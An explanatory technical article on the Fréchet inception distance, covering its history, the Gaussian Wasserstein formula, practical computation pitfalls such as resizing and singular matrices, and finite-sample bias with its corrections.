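# The Fréchet inception distance in image evaluation and model monitoring

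## What does the Fréchet inception distance compare, and where does it come from?

The Fréchet inception distance (FID) measures how far a set of computer-generated images is from a set of real ones. To compute it, one passes both sets through an image-recognition network, summarises each set by its average and its pattern of variation, and measures the gap between the two summaries. A value of zero means the summaries are identical. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues introduced the measure in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017), and it became researchers' usual score for comparing image generators. The same calculation is also used in monitoring, where the inputs that reach a model in use take the place of the generated images.

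Image generators need such a measure because their outputs can't be marked right or wrong the way a classifier's labels can. A face generator may produce any of countless faces, and none has to match a training photograph (a generator that reproduced its training photographs would be of little use). But one can check whether its images as a group resemble the real ones. Judging images one at a time also misses mode collapse, a common fault in which a generator produces the same few images repeatedly, because each image may look excellent.

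Human judges are the obvious alternative. In *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*, Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016) paid online annotators to tell generated images from real ones. The results varied with the set-up of the task and the annotators' motivation. They also changed drastically when annotators received feedback on their mistakes, because they learned where to look for flaws.

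### Features, means and covariances

Comparing images pixel by pixel works badly because shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel may change nearly every pixel value, though a viewer sees the same picture. FID therefore starts with a feature extractor. This is a trained network, frozen so that it no longer learns, which turns an image into a vector of numbers called its features. FID uses Inception-v3, which was trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet collection. The features are the 2,048 numbers from the network's last pooling layer, just before the classification step, and its final classification is discarded. Features learned for sorting these photographs may not suit other kinds of image as well.

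For example, suppose an extractor has only two features, one that is high when a picture contains fur and one that is high when it contains whiskers. Three real photographs give (0, 0), (2, 2) and (4, 4), so fur and whiskers rise together. Three generated images give (0, 4), (2, 2) and (4, 0), so the first has whiskers without fur, the second has some of each, and the third has fur without whiskers.

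The mean vector lists the average of each feature, and here it is (2, 2) for both sets. The covariance matrix is a square table whose diagonal holds each feature's variance, which measures how widely the feature spreads around its average. The other entries are covariances, which are positive when two features tend to rise together and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. In the example, every variance is 4 in both sets, but the covariance between fur and whiskers is +4 for the photographs and −4 for the generated images. Comparing only the averages, or each feature on its own, would show no difference between the sets.

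With 2,048 features, the mean vector has 2,048 entries and the covariance matrix has about 2.1 million distinct ones. FID treats each set of features as a Gaussian, the many-dimensional version of the bell curve, because a mean and a covariance matrix completely determine a Gaussian. It doesn't measure differences between the two sets beyond their means and covariances.

### The Inception score

FID had a predecessor that uses the same network in another way. Salimans and colleagues proposed the Inception score in 2016 as an automatic substitute for their annotators. It keeps the network's final answer, a list of probabilities over the ImageNet classes, written $p(y|x)$ for image $x$ and class $y$. A picture of a recognisable object should concentrate the probability on few classes. The average of these lists over all generated images, $p(y)$, should on the other hand spread over many classes,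 since the generator ought to produce variety. The score joins both demands:

$$\text{IS} = \exp\big(\mathbb{E}_x\, \mathrm{KL}(p(y|x)\,\|\,p(y))\big)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one list of probabilities differs from another. If every image is a goldfish, each image's list equals the average list, so the divergence is zero and the score is 1. If the images fall evenly into ten classes and the network is certain about each image, the score is 10. The highest possible score is the number of classes. Salimans and colleagues found that the score correlated very well with human judgment. They advised computing it on a large sample, such as 50,000 images, because it partly measures diversity.

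Its main gap is visible in the formula, which has no term for the real images. A generator trained on bedrooms that somehow produced one flawless picture for each ImageNet class would reach the highest possible score. Other complaints follow from the reliance on classes:

- *Inception Score, Label Smoothing, Gradient Vanishing and -log(D(x)) Alternative* (2017) criticises the score for leaving out how the classes are distributed in the real data. An even spread raises the score even where the real data are lopsided.
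- Variety counts only between classes, according to *Gaussian Mixture Generative Adversarial Networks for Diverse Datasets* (2018). A generator with a single dog picture for "dog" loses nothing by it.
- On photographs of house numbers the values come out low, as *Reducing Noise in GAN Training with Variance Reduced Extragradient* (2019) reports, because digits hardly occur among the ImageNet classes.

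### A distance between probability laws

Comparing generated images with real ones requires a distance between two distributions. FID uses one that the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet published in 1957. Wu (2026) follows its history in *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances*, a one-author preprint that Wu says was prepared with extensive help from language models.

Fréchet asked how far apart the probability distributions of two random numbers are. His starting point, which he credited to his friend Paul Lévy, was to consider every way the two numbers can occur together without changing either distribution, find the typical gap between them in each case, and take the smallest. Mathematicians now call each such joint arrangement a coupling. Suppose X is 0 or 2 with equal chance, and Y is 1 or 3 with equal chance. If the low values always occur together, and so do the high values, the average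 squared gap is 1. It is 3 if X and Y are independent, and 5 if the low value of each always occurs with the high value of the other. The smallest value, 1, is the squared distance between the distributions.

For squared gaps, Fréchet found that the average depends on the coupling through one quantity only, the correlation $r$ between X and Y:

$$\mathbb{E}(X-Y)^2 = (a-a')^2 + \sigma^2 + \sigma'^2 - 2\sigma\sigma' r$$

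Here $a$ and $a'$ are the means, and $\sigma$ and $\sigma'$ are the standard deviations. The best coupling is therefore the one with the highest possible correlation. For two bell curves, the correlation can reach 1, which leaves $(a-a')^2 + (\sigma-\sigma')^2$, where the first term measures the difference in averages and the second measures the difference in spread. This quantity is now called the squared 2-Wasserstein distance.

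FID needs the same thing for vectors of features. Dowson and Landau (1982), in *The Fréchet distance between multivariate normal distributions*, gave a formula that uses only the two mean vectors and the two covariance matrices. Olkin and Pukelsheim studied the same minimisation that year in *The Distance between Two Random Vectors with Given Dispersion Matrices*. In 1990, Matthias Gelbrich showed, in a result Wu also describes, that for any two distributions with given means and covariances, Gaussian or not, this formula gives a lower bound on the true squared distance. It can therefore understate the distance between sets of non-Gaussian features, but cannot overstate it.

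A search for "Fréchet distance" will more often turn up a different quantity, a distance between curves that goes back to Fréchet's 1906 doctoral thesis. It is usually explained with a person walking a dog. Each follows a separate path at any speed but never backwards, and the distance is the length of the shortest leash that lets both finish. Researchers in computational geometry use this distance, and Eiter and Mannila (1994), in *Computing Discrete Fréchet Distance*, gave a simple algorithm for approximating it.

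The Fréchet distance between two curves can be zero when the distance between the corresponding probability distributions is not. Wu's example compares a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 with the square root of such a number. Listed from the lowest percentile to the highest, the values of each run from 0 to 1 without turning back. The distance between these curves is zero because the walkers can choose their speeds and stay together the whole way. The distance between the probability distributions, which is the kind FID uses, is greater than zero because the distributions differ: the median is 0.5 for the first and about 0.71 for the second.

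### The 2017 paper and its test

Heusel and colleagues combined this distance with the Inception network in a paper that was mainly about training generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN consists of a generator, which makes images, and a discriminator, which learns to tell them from real ones while the generator learns to fool it. This training is often unstable. Heusel and colleagues proposed giving the two networks separate learning rates and proved that training then converges under stated assumptions. They also needed a way to show that the images improved.

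Heusel and colleagues reasoned that two distributions are the same if every function in a rich enough family has the same average under both. They used polynomials as the family and applied them to Inception features instead of pixels. The averages of polynomials are the moments of a distribution, and they kept only the first two, the mean and the covariance, "for practical reasons". They assumed a Gaussian because it has the highest entropy of all distributions with a given mean and covariance, and so adds the least further structure. This makes the Gaussian a convenient choice, but it is not evidence that Inception features follow one.

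In their experiments, they computed the real statistics from the whole training set and the generated statistics from 50,000 images. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the best FID of one GAN design fell from 21.4 with a single learning rate to 12.5 with separate rates. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, the improvement was slight, from 37.7 to 36.9. The team also took a falling FID as a sign of stable training when setting the learning rates, and ended training once the best models' FID no longer fell.

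Before relying on the distance, Heusel and colleagues checked that it responds sensibly to image damage. They took 50,000 randomly chosen CelebA photographs, applied each kind of damage at zero and at three increasing levels, and computed the distance to the statistics of the full, undamaged collection.

| Disturbance | What changed | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Each image blended with random noise | 25%, 50%, 75% noise |
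| Gaussian blur | Each image smoothed | Blur width 1, 2, 4 |
| Black rectangles | Five rectangles placed at random | Size 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 relative to the image |
| Swirl | The centre of the image twisted into a spiral | Strength 1, 2, 4 |
| Salt and pepper | Random pixels turned black or white | 10%, 20%, 30% of pixels |
| Contamination | Faces replaced by ImageNet photographs | 25%, 50%, 75% of the set |

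FID rose at every step for all six disturbances. To plot the Inception score as a distance, the team subtracted it from its upper bound, so the result should also have risen with the damage. Instead it fluctuated, stayed flat or, in the worst case, fell, which apparently means that the score improved as the images got worse. One would most expect this with contamination, because ImageNet photographs add confidently recognised objects from a thousand classes to a set that should contain only faces.

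The test showed only that, within a given kind of damage on one collection of faces, more damage gave a higher FID. Heusel and colleagues also describe the result as consistent with human judgment, but they collected no human ratings for the test and assumed that heavier damage looks worse. They also did not test whether FID ranks different kinds of damage as a person would, such as a slight blur against a slight swirl. The damage was also coarser than the mistakes generators make.

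Researchers have since changed the feature extractor to build related measures, such as the Fréchet video distance and the Fréchet audio distance.

### From generated images to live inputs

The disturbance test compared clean photographs with damaged ones and involved no generator. An engineer who monitors a working model can make a similar comparison. Suppose a classifier processes images from a roadside camera. The engineer keeps the features of a clean reference set on which the classifier is known to work, and compares them with the features of each new batch of live images. If the lens fogs up, the batch should drift away from the reference set, much as the blurred faces did. The comparison needs no correct labels for the live images, which is useful because labels usually arrive late or never.

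The fogged lens is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a model receives in use and those in its reference set. Shift can also occur when every image is sharp. A camera moved from a city to the countryside will send more images of tractors and fewer of buses, which resembles the contamination test more than the blur test. Shift is a property of a whole collection of inputs. Some shifts don't harm the model's performance.

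An adversarial example is a single input that someone has deliberately altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets it wrong. The attacker searches for a small change that pushes the model towards a wrong answer, commonly by calculating how the model's output responds to each pixel, rather than adding noise at random.

The definition has to limit the change, called the perturbation budget, because an attacker who could alter anything might swap the stop sign for a picture of a tree, and the model would be right to change its answer. Researchers often set this limit for each pixel. On a brightness scale from 0 to 255, a budget of 8 means that no pixel value may move by more than 8 steps. Others cap the overall size of the change by adding up the squared differences across all pixels, which allows a large change in a few places. The mildest noise in the 2017 test, a 25% blend, could move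 a pixel by up to 64 steps, eight times the 8-step budget.

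## How is the distance computed from two Gaussian fits?

Two probability distributions can be pictured as piles of sand. The squared 2-Wasserstein distance between them is the smallest possible average, over all grains, of the squared distance a grain travels when one pile is turned into the other. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), a survey of decision-making under uncertain probabilities, uses the same picture for a whole family of distances, which differ in how they weigh each movement.

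In symbols, the squared distance between distributions $P$ and $Q$ is

$$W_2^2(P,Q)=\min_{\text{couplings}}\ \mathbb{E}\,\|X-Y\|^2$$

Here $X$ and $Y$ are random vectors with distributions $P$ and $Q$, and $\|X-Y\|^2$ is the sum of the squared differences between their entries. For FID, each vector holds the 2,048 Inception features of an image, so the grains move through feature space rather than across the picture.

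### The formula for Gaussians

With two sets of 50,000 images, a search for the cheapest matching would involve 2.5 billion possible pairs. Two Gaussians need no such search, because their distance has an exact formula. Bhatia, Jain and Lim (2017), in *On the Bures-Wasserstein distance between positive definite matrices*, derive it from the average cost of an arbitrary coupling. With the means included, that cost is

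$$\mathbb{E}\|X-Y\|^2=\|m_1-m_2\|^2+\mathrm{tr}(C_1)+\mathrm{tr}(C_2)-2\,\mathrm{tr}(K)$$

The mean vectors are $m_1$ and $m_2$, and the covariance matrices are $C_1$ and $C_2$. The trace, tr, is the sum of the entries on a matrix's diagonal, so $\mathrm{tr}(C_1)$ is the total variance of the features in $X$. The matrix $K$ contains the covariances between the features of $X$ and those of $Y$. This is Fréchet's formula for single numbers again, with $\mathrm{tr}(K)$ in place of $\sigma\sigma' r$.

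Only $K$ depends on the coupling, so the cheapest coupling is the one with the largest $\mathrm{tr}(K)$. There is a limit to how large it can be. $X$ and $Y$ together form one long vector, and no weighted sum of that vector's entries can have a negative variance. For single numbers, this rule keeps the correlation at or below 1. For vectors, Bhatia and colleagues prove that the largest trace it allows is that of $(C_1^{1/2}C_2C_1^{1/2})^{1/2}$. The shorter expression $(C_1C_2)^{1/2}$ has the same trace, and Heusel and colleagues use it in their definition of FID:

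$$d^2=\|m_1-m_2\|^2+\mathrm{tr}\big(C_1+C_2-2(C_1C_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

The exponent ½ stands for the matrix square root, a matrix that gives the original when multiplied by itself. For a diagonal matrix, whose off-diagonal entries are all zero, one can take the square root of each diagonal entry. For other matrices, taking the square root of each entry generally gives the wrong result.

To achieve this minimum, every point $x$ moves to $m_2+T(x-m_1)$, where $T$ is a matrix that depends only on the two covariance matrices. This shifts the whole cloud of points and stretches or shrinks it by a fixed factor in each of several directions. A stretched Gaussian is still a Gaussian, so the moved cloud matches the target exactly. *Relative Translation Invariant Wasserstein Distance* (2024) credits the formula to two 1984 papers, one by Givens and Shortt and one by Knott and Smith, besides the two 1982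 papers by Dowson and Landau and by Olkin and Pukelsheim.

The formula adds a mean term and a covariance term. The mean term, $\|m_1-m_2\|^2$, is the squared distance between the averages. The covariance term measures how much the two fits differ in spread and correlation. Mathematicians also call it the squared Bures distance, as *Schrödinger encounters Fisher and Rao* (2021) does in a survey of related geometry. That name comes from quantum information theory, where the same expression compares the states of quantum systems.

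Researchers report the squared distance, $d^2$, as FID. Heusel and colleagues use the name FID for $d$, but their formula gives $d^2$. The FID code in the documentation of PyTorch, a machine-learning library, also returns the sum without a final square root. If two sets differ only in their means, doubling the gap therefore quadruples FID, and an FID of 40 corresponds to twice the distance of an FID of 10. Squared distances also don't add up along a line. If three sets differ only in the mean of one feature, which is 0, 1 and 2 respectively, FID is 1 between neighbouring sets but 4 between the outer two.

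### Worked examples

Plotted on paper, points from a Gaussian with two features form an oval cloud. The axes of the oval are the directions in which the points spread most and least. If two clouds have their axes in the same directions, the covariance term becomes a sum over the axes:

$$\sum_i(\sigma_i-\sigma_i')^2$$

Here $\sigma_i$ and $\sigma_i'$ are the standard deviations of the two clouds along axis $i$. Rotating the coordinates to align with these axes makes both covariance matrices diagonal, with entries $\sigma_i^2$ and $\sigma_i'^2$. The square root of their product then has entries $\sigma_i\sigma_i'$. Each axis therefore contributes $\sigma_i^2+\sigma_i'^2-2\sigma_i\sigma_i'$, which equals $(\sigma_i-\sigma_i')^2$.

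Suppose one set has mean (0, 0) and variances 4 and 1, and a second has mean (1, 0) and variances 1 and 1. Neither has any correlation, so the covariance matrices are diag(4, 1) and diag(1, 1). The mean term is $(0-1)^2+(0-0)^2=1$. The standard deviations are 2 and 1 in the first set and 1 and 1 in the second, so the covariance term is $(2-1)^2+(1-1)^2=1$. The Fréchet distance is $1+1=2$.

The movement with the smallest average squared distance gives the same answer. It halves each point's first coordinate $x$ and adds 1, so the point moves by $1-x/2$. Because $x$ has mean 0 and variance 4, the average of $(1-x/2)^2$ is $1+4/4=2$.

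For a difference in correlation alone, take two sets with equal means and with every variance equal to 1. The two features are uncorrelated in one set and have a correlation of 0.6 in the other. Correlation stretches the cloud along the diagonal on which both features rise together, so the variance is 1.6 along that diagonal and 0.4 across it. The uncorrelated cloud is round, with variance 1 in every direction, and one may use these same diagonals as its axes. The means agree, so the distance is

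$$(1-\sqrt{1.6})^2+(1-\sqrt{0.4})^2\approx 0.070+0.135=0.205$$

In the example of fur and whiskers, the features of the photographs have variance 8 along the diagonal and 0 across it, while those of the generated images have variance 0 along it and 8 across it. The same calculation gives a distance of $(\sqrt 8-0)^2+(0-\sqrt 8)^2=16$.

If the axes point in different directions, one needs the full formula. Between diag(4, 1) and the set with correlation 0.6, the covariance term is about 1.273. Adding the 1 for the unequal variances to the 0.205 for the correlation would give only 1.205, so one can't in general calculate the two effects separately and add them. Bhatia and colleagues also describe the covariance term geometrically for every case. It is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of the two covariance matrices' square roots, after one root is rotated to match the other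 as closely as possible.

### From images to a number

In practice, the calculation has six steps:

1. Resize every image, real and generated, to 299 by 299 pixels, the size of the ImageNet crops on which Inception-v3's developers trained it.
2. Pass each image through the network as far as the last pooling layer, which gives 2,048 features.
3. Average the feature vectors of each set to get $m_1$ and $m_2$.
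4. Form the covariance matrices $C_1$ and $C_2$. For every pair of features, multiply their deviations from the mean in each image, add up the products over the set, and divide by the number of images minus one.
5. Multiply the two covariance matrices, take the matrix square root of the product, and find its trace.
6. Add the squared gap between the means to the traces of $C_1$ and $C_2$, and subtract twice the trace from step 5.

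Step 2 also involves averaging. *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2022) describes the network's output just before the pooling layer as 2,048 grids of 8 by 8 numbers. Each grid shows how strongly one learned pattern is present in each part of the picture. The pooling layer replaces each grid with its average, so a feature measures how much of a pattern is present but not where it is.

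One can add an image to a set without repeating steps 3 and 4. If $m$ and $C$ describe the old set, $f$ is the new image's feature vector and $N$ is the new number of images, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues use

$$m'=\tfrac{N-1}{N}\,m+\tfrac1N f,\qquad C'=\tfrac{N-2}{N-1}\,C+\tfrac1N (f-m)(f-m)^{\top}$$

The last product is a square table containing the product of every pair of the new image's deviations. When the 50,000th image is added, the mean moves 1/50,000 of the way towards $f$. Computing the distance doesn't require the original photographs once their mean and covariance are known, and research groups often share these statistics instead of recomputing them.

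Sharing Gaussian fits can cause trouble if the groups resize images differently. In *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021) shrank face photographs from 1,024 to 299 pixels a side with several common functions. They used the bicubic function of PIL, an image-processing library, as the standard, and computed the FID between its output and that of each function. They then repeated the comparison with faces from StyleGAN2, a strong image generator, in place of the second set of photographs.

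| Function applied to the second set | FID, same photographs | FID, StyleGAN2 faces |
|---|---|---|
| PIL, bicubic | 0 | 2.98 |
| PIL, bilinear | 0.64 | 4.03 |
| TensorFlow, bilinear | 4.34 | 7.45 |
| PyTorch, bilinear | 4.36 | 7.45 |
| Nearest pixel | 7.43 | 10.67 |

The middle column should be close to zero, since it compares photographs with themselves. But resizing with the TensorFlow or PyTorch function alone produces a larger FID than the generator's faces do under consistent resizing. The cause is aliasing, which occurs when a function shrinks an image without first blurring away detail too fine for the smaller size. The more the image shrinks, the more blurring it needs. The two PIL functions do this. With their default settings, the TensorFlow and PyTorch functions blurred by a fixed amount, and the leftover detail turned into jagged patterns, such as in hair and on the rims of glasses.

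File format also affects the FID. Parmar and colleagues saved a collection of face photographs, 256 pixels a side, as JPEG files at quality 75, PIL's default, and compared them with uncompressed copies. The FID between the two sets was about 21, though the images look the same. At the time, the FIDs of recent generators on this collection typically differed by less than 1. Rounding pixel values to whole numbers changed the FID by less than 0.01.

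The team recommended that everyone use the same resizing function, one that adjusts its blurring to how much the image shrinks. Using the same function on both sets removes the mismatch in the table, but in the team's tests, the choice of function could still change which model ranked best.

### When a covariance matrix is singular

Step 5 can go wrong when a covariance matrix is singular, meaning the features have no spread in some direction. The three photographs in the fur and whiskers example lie on a line, so their features have no spread perpendicular to it. With 2,048 features, the matrix is always singular when a set has fewer than 2,049 images, because $N$ points can spread in at most $N-1$ directions. It can also be singular for a larger set, for example if some feature is zero in every image.

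The formula still holds. *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space* (2021) notes that it gives the exact distance between any two Gaussians, including singular ones, and the value of 16 above came from two singular matrices. But computers store numbers with limited precision, so a quantity that should be exactly zero may come out slightly negative, and its square root is then imaginary. The routine that finds the matrix square root may also return infinite or undefined entries.

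Software handles these failures in different ways. The code in PyTorch's documentation drops the imaginary parts if those on the diagonal are within about 0.001 of zero, and otherwise stops with an error. If the square root has infinite or undefined entries, the code multiplies each feature's two standard deviations and uses the sum of these products in place of the trace, which ignores all correlations between features. On the fur and whiskers example, this would give $8+8-16=0$ instead of 16.

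MONAI, a library for medical imaging, instead prints a warning and adds 0.000001 to every variance on the diagonals. The effect is small in any one direction. For example, if one set has a standard deviation of 1 in some direction and the other has 0, that direction's contribution to the distance falls from 1 to about 0.998. But a user who sees only the final number can't tell whether the software made a repair, or which one. Even with exact arithmetic, the means and covariances are estimates from a limited number of images.

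### What zero means and what the Gaussian leaves out

The Fréchet distance is zero only if both of its terms are zero. The mean term is zero only when the means are equal, and Bhatia and colleagues prove that the covariance term is zero only when the covariance matrices are equal. If the distance is zero, the distributions therefore have the same mean and covariance, but they may still differ in other ways.

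For example, suppose a fair coin counts as +1 for heads and −1 for tails, so its mean is 0 and its variance is 1. The standard normal distribution, or bell curve, has the same mean and variance, so the Fréchet distance computed from these moments is 0. Yet the coin never gives a value near 0, where the bell curve is highest. Sending every positive number to +1 and every negative number to −1 turns the bell curve into the coin's distribution with the smallest possible average squared movement. That average is $2-2\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.40, which is the true squared 2-Wasserstein distance.

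Image features can differ in the same way. Suppose one feature measures brightness, and the real photographs show either full daylight or deep night. A generator that produced mostly dusk scenes, with a few very bright and very dark ones, could match both the mean and the variance. A developer could also aim for this match without improving the images.

"Fitting a Gaussian" only means computing a mean and a covariance matrix, which is possible for any set of two or more feature vectors. If the features aren't Gaussian, the formula gives Gelbrich's lower bound on the true squared distance.

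The proof in *Distributionally Robust Optimization* builds on the same derivation. The expected squared distance under a coupling depends on the coupling only through $K$. The true squared distance is the minimum over the set of matrices $K$ that couplings of the two distributions can produce. The Gaussian formula minimizes over the set of all $K$ compatible with the two covariance matrices, including any that the distributions can't produce. The second set contains the first, so the Gaussian minimum can't exceed the true squared distance. So if one knew the means and covariances exactly, a Fréchet distance of 5 would guarantee a true squared distance of at least 5, but a Fréchet distance of 0 would show only that the means and covariances match.

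The bound can also be exact for distributions that aren't Gaussian. *Geometric Dataset Distances via Optimal Transport* (2020) gives the case of two elliptical distributions of the same type, such as points spread evenly inside two different ovals. Shifting and stretching turns one into the other, as it does with two Gaussians. It can't turn a Gaussian into points spread evenly inside a disc, so the bound isn't exact for that pair.

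The mean term is exact whatever the shapes of the distributions. The squared 2-Wasserstein distance between any two distributions with finite variances is the squared distance between their means plus the squared 2-Wasserstein distance between them after both are shifted to mean zero. *Relative Translation Invariant Wasserstein Distance* treats this second distance as a measure in its own right, and for Gaussians it is the Bures distance. Only the covariance term can therefore underestimate the true distance. It misses differences such as separate clusters, skew or a few extreme values when they leave the covariance matrix unchanged.

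## How far can a reported value be trusted at a given sample size?

The formula for FID uses two means and two covariance matrices. A generator's exact mean and covariance are unknown, so researchers estimate them from a sample of its images. They usually compute FID by putting these estimates directly into the formula, which gives the plug-in estimate. This estimate is too high on average, and the average error is called the finite-sample bias.

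The bias is easiest to see with a perfect generator, whose true FID is 0. A sample of its images will almost never have exactly the mean and covariance of the distribution it came from, and any mismatch makes the squared distance positive, so the errors can't cancel. Similarly, the share of heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin is as likely to be above one half as below it, but its squared gap from one half is never negative and averages 0.0025.

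The estimate is also too high on average when the true distance isn't zero. Suppose the means differ by 3 in one feature, which should add 9 to the distance, and the estimated gap is equally likely to be 2.9 or 3.1. The squares, 8.41 and 9.61, average 9.01. The covariance term is too high because it involves a square root. Suppose both true variances are 1, and the estimate for the generated images is equally likely to be 0.64 or 1.36. That estimate is right on average, but the standard deviations, 0.8 and about 1.17, average only 0.98. The formula subtracts twice the product of the two standard deviations, so on average it subtracts too little.

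### A worked case

Let $d$ now be the number of features, not the distance as in the FID formula, and let $n$ be the number of generated images. Suppose we know the reference distribution exactly, and it is $N(0, I)$, a Gaussian with uncorrelated features that each have mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose also that the generated images come from this same distribution, so the true distance is 0.

The average of $n$ values with variance 1 has variance $1/n$. Each feature therefore adds $1/n$ to the mean term on average, and the $d$ features together add $d/n$.

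The covariance term follows from a series expansion by Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance*. Each estimated variance adds about $1/(2n)$ on average, and so does each estimated covariance between two features. There are $d$ variances and $d(d-1)/2$ covariances, which makes $d(d+1)/2$ entries in total. The expected value of the plug-in estimate is therefore

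$$\frac{d}{n}+\frac{d(d+1)}{4n}$$

With 2,048 features and 50,000 images, this is about 0.04 + 21. A perfect generator would score 21. With 10,000 images it would score about 105, and it would take more than a million images to bring the covariance term below 1. The mean term hardly matters because it involves only 2,048 estimated numbers, whereas the covariance matrix has about 2.1 million. (The formula leaves out smaller terms, which add roughly 0.1 at 50,000 images.)

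The error also shows in the shape of the cloud of points. The true cloud is round, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. A sample of 50,000 points is slightly lopsided, with standard deviations from about 0.8 to 1.2 along its principal axes. Each axis adds only about 0.01 to the distance, but all 2,048 together add about 20.

### The bias on real images

Inception features have smaller, unequal variances, and both properties reduce the bias. If every variance were 0.1 instead of 1, the bias would be a tenth as large. Unequal variances lower it further. In the expansion by Chen and colleagues, when the two distributions are the same, a pair of axes with variances $a$ and $b$ contributes $ab/(a+b)$ divided by $n$. This is $0.5/n$ when both variances are 1, but $0.095/n$ when they are 1.9 and 0.1, which have the same total.

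Chen and colleagues measured the error on seven generators trained on ImageNet. The plug-in estimate was off by about 0.63 on average with 50,000 images and by 3.6 with 10,000. Because nobody knows the true values, they used estimates from 300,000 images per generator as the standard.

Comparing two sets of real photographs also shows the bias. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues, 2018) compared the training photographs of CIFAR-10 with its test photographs, which should be about zero distance apart. With 10,000 images, the estimate was about 8.1 and still falling as the sample grew. In the paper's experiments with 25,000 images, real test photographs of bedrooms scored 2.49 and real celebrity photographs scored 2.25. Even an excellent generator should not be expected to score lower than these values in those experiments.

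Two FIDs are comparable only if both come from the same number of images. Some researchers have reported FID on 50,000 images and others on 10,000. By Chen and colleagues' measurements, that difference alone would separate the scores of two equally good ImageNet generators by about 3 points. The problem is harder in monitoring, where a window of live inputs may hold only a few hundred images.

### Can the bias change a ranking?

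Using the same number of images for every generator does not remove the problem, because the bias also depends on the generator. A generator that produces the same image every time has no spread to estimate, so its plug-in estimate has no bias. The estimate for a generator with more varied output generally has more bias, which counts against that generator even though the measure is meant to reward variety.

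Suppose generator A has a true FID of 10.0 and a bias of $60{,}000/n$, where $n$ is the number of images, while generator B has a true FID of 10.5 and a bias of $20{,}000/n$. With 50,000 images, A scores 11.2 and B scores 10.9, so B looks better even though A has the lower true FID. A scores lower than B only with more than 80,000 images.

Bińkowski and colleagues showed that FID estimated from a finite sample can rank two models in the wrong order, even when all the distributions are one-dimensional Gaussians. They also gave an example with 2,048 features, closer to FID's usual setting, in which 50,000 samples reliably produce the wrong order. In *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, Chong and Forsyth (2019) trained two GANs with the same design and found that which one had the lower FID depended on the number of images used to compute it.

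The later measurements on ImageNet support a milder view than Chong and Forsyth's conclusion that no comparison at a fixed number of images is reliable. Across the seven generators, the error of the plug-in estimate had a standard deviation of only about 0.03 with 50,000 images and about 0.13 with 10,000. Most of the bias therefore cancels when one compares two such generators at the same sample size, and at 50,000 images only gaps of less than about 0.1 are at much risk of being unreliable. However, these were all strong generators trained on the same photographs. The biases could differ more between, say, a generator with varied output and one that has collapsed to producing a few images.

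Repeating the calculation with new images won't reveal the bias, because the estimates are all too high by about the same amount. Chong and Forsyth computed FID 50 times for each of five generators, with 50,000 fresh images each time, and the standard deviations were between 0.04 and 0.06. A user who sees such close agreement may well mistake the average for the true value.

Bińkowski and colleagues proved that FID has no unbiased estimator, meaning that no calculation from a fixed number of images is right on average for every pair of distributions. Some kernel distances do have one. The proof does not establish how small FID's bias can be made.

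### Extrapolating to infinitely many images

Chong and Forsyth's correction relies on the bias shrinking in a predictable way. The error in an average of $n$ values has mean zero and a variance proportional to $1/n$. FID is a smooth, curved function of such averages. If it were a straight line, the errors would cancel, but the curvature leaves a remainder proportional to the squared error. The expected estimate is therefore approximately

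$$\text{FID}_n\approx\text{FID}_\infty+\frac{K}{n}$$

where $\text{FID}_\infty$ is the value for an unlimited number of generated images and $K$ is a constant that depends on the generator. Plotted against $1/n$, the estimates should lie on a straight line with slope $K$. The point where the line reaches $1/n=0$ gives the corrected value.

The procedure needs no more images than an ordinary FID:

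1. Generate a pool of images, such as 50,000, and compute their features once.
2. Choose 15 sample sizes at even steps from 5,000 up to the full pool.
3. For each size, shuffle the pool, take that many images and compute FID.
4. Fit a straight line to the 15 values against $1/n$ and read off the intercept.

In the example above, generator A would score 12.4 with 25,000 images and 11.2 with 50,000. Two points are enough to fit a line here, and its intercept is $2\times11.2-12.4=10.0$, the true value.

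For the generators that Chong and Forsyth tried, the values lay close to straight lines. They couldn't check the intercept directly, so they used 50,000 images to predict the FID at 100,000, then generated 100,000 images to test the prediction. The predictions were very accurate. This supports using the method to extrapolate to twice the sample size, but extrapolating to an infinite sample assumes that the line stays straight.

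A Sobol sequence fills a space more evenly than random draws do, and choosing the generator's inputs from one also reduced the random scatter in FID. For one GAN, the standard deviation fell from 0.058 to 0.044. The same extrapolation works for the Inception score, which is biased downwards at finite sample sizes.

### How many images are necessary?

Chen and colleagues worked out how the error of each method grows with the number of features. Their proofs assume that both sets of features are exactly Gaussian and that the reference distribution is known. They also fix the scale so that no direction has a variance above 1 and the means are at most 1 apart.

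Assuming a known reference is close to common practice, since research groups often reuse shared statistics. The Gaussian assumption is less realistic. Inception features are never negative, and Bińkowski and colleagues found that typically about 2% are exactly zero, which would practically never happen with a Gaussian.

| Method | Error with $n$ images | Images needed for a fixed error |
|---|---|---|
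| Plug-in estimate | $\sqrt{d/n}+d^2/n$ | $d^2$ |
| Straight-line extrapolation | $\sqrt{d/n}+d^3/n^2$ | $d^{3/2}$ |
| Extrapolation of order $k$ | $\sqrt{d/n}+d^{k+2}/n^{k+1}$ | $d^{(k+2)/(k+1)}$ |
| Relative Taylor debiasing | $\sqrt{d/n}$ | $d$ |

The first part of each error, $\sqrt{d/n}$, is random scatter, and the second part is bias. The table leaves out constant factors, so it doesn't give a recommended number of images, but it does show how the methods compare as the number of features grows. For 2,048 features, $d^2$ is about 4.2 million, $d^{3/2}$ about 93,000, and $d^{4/3}$, which applies to extrapolation of order 2, about 26,000.

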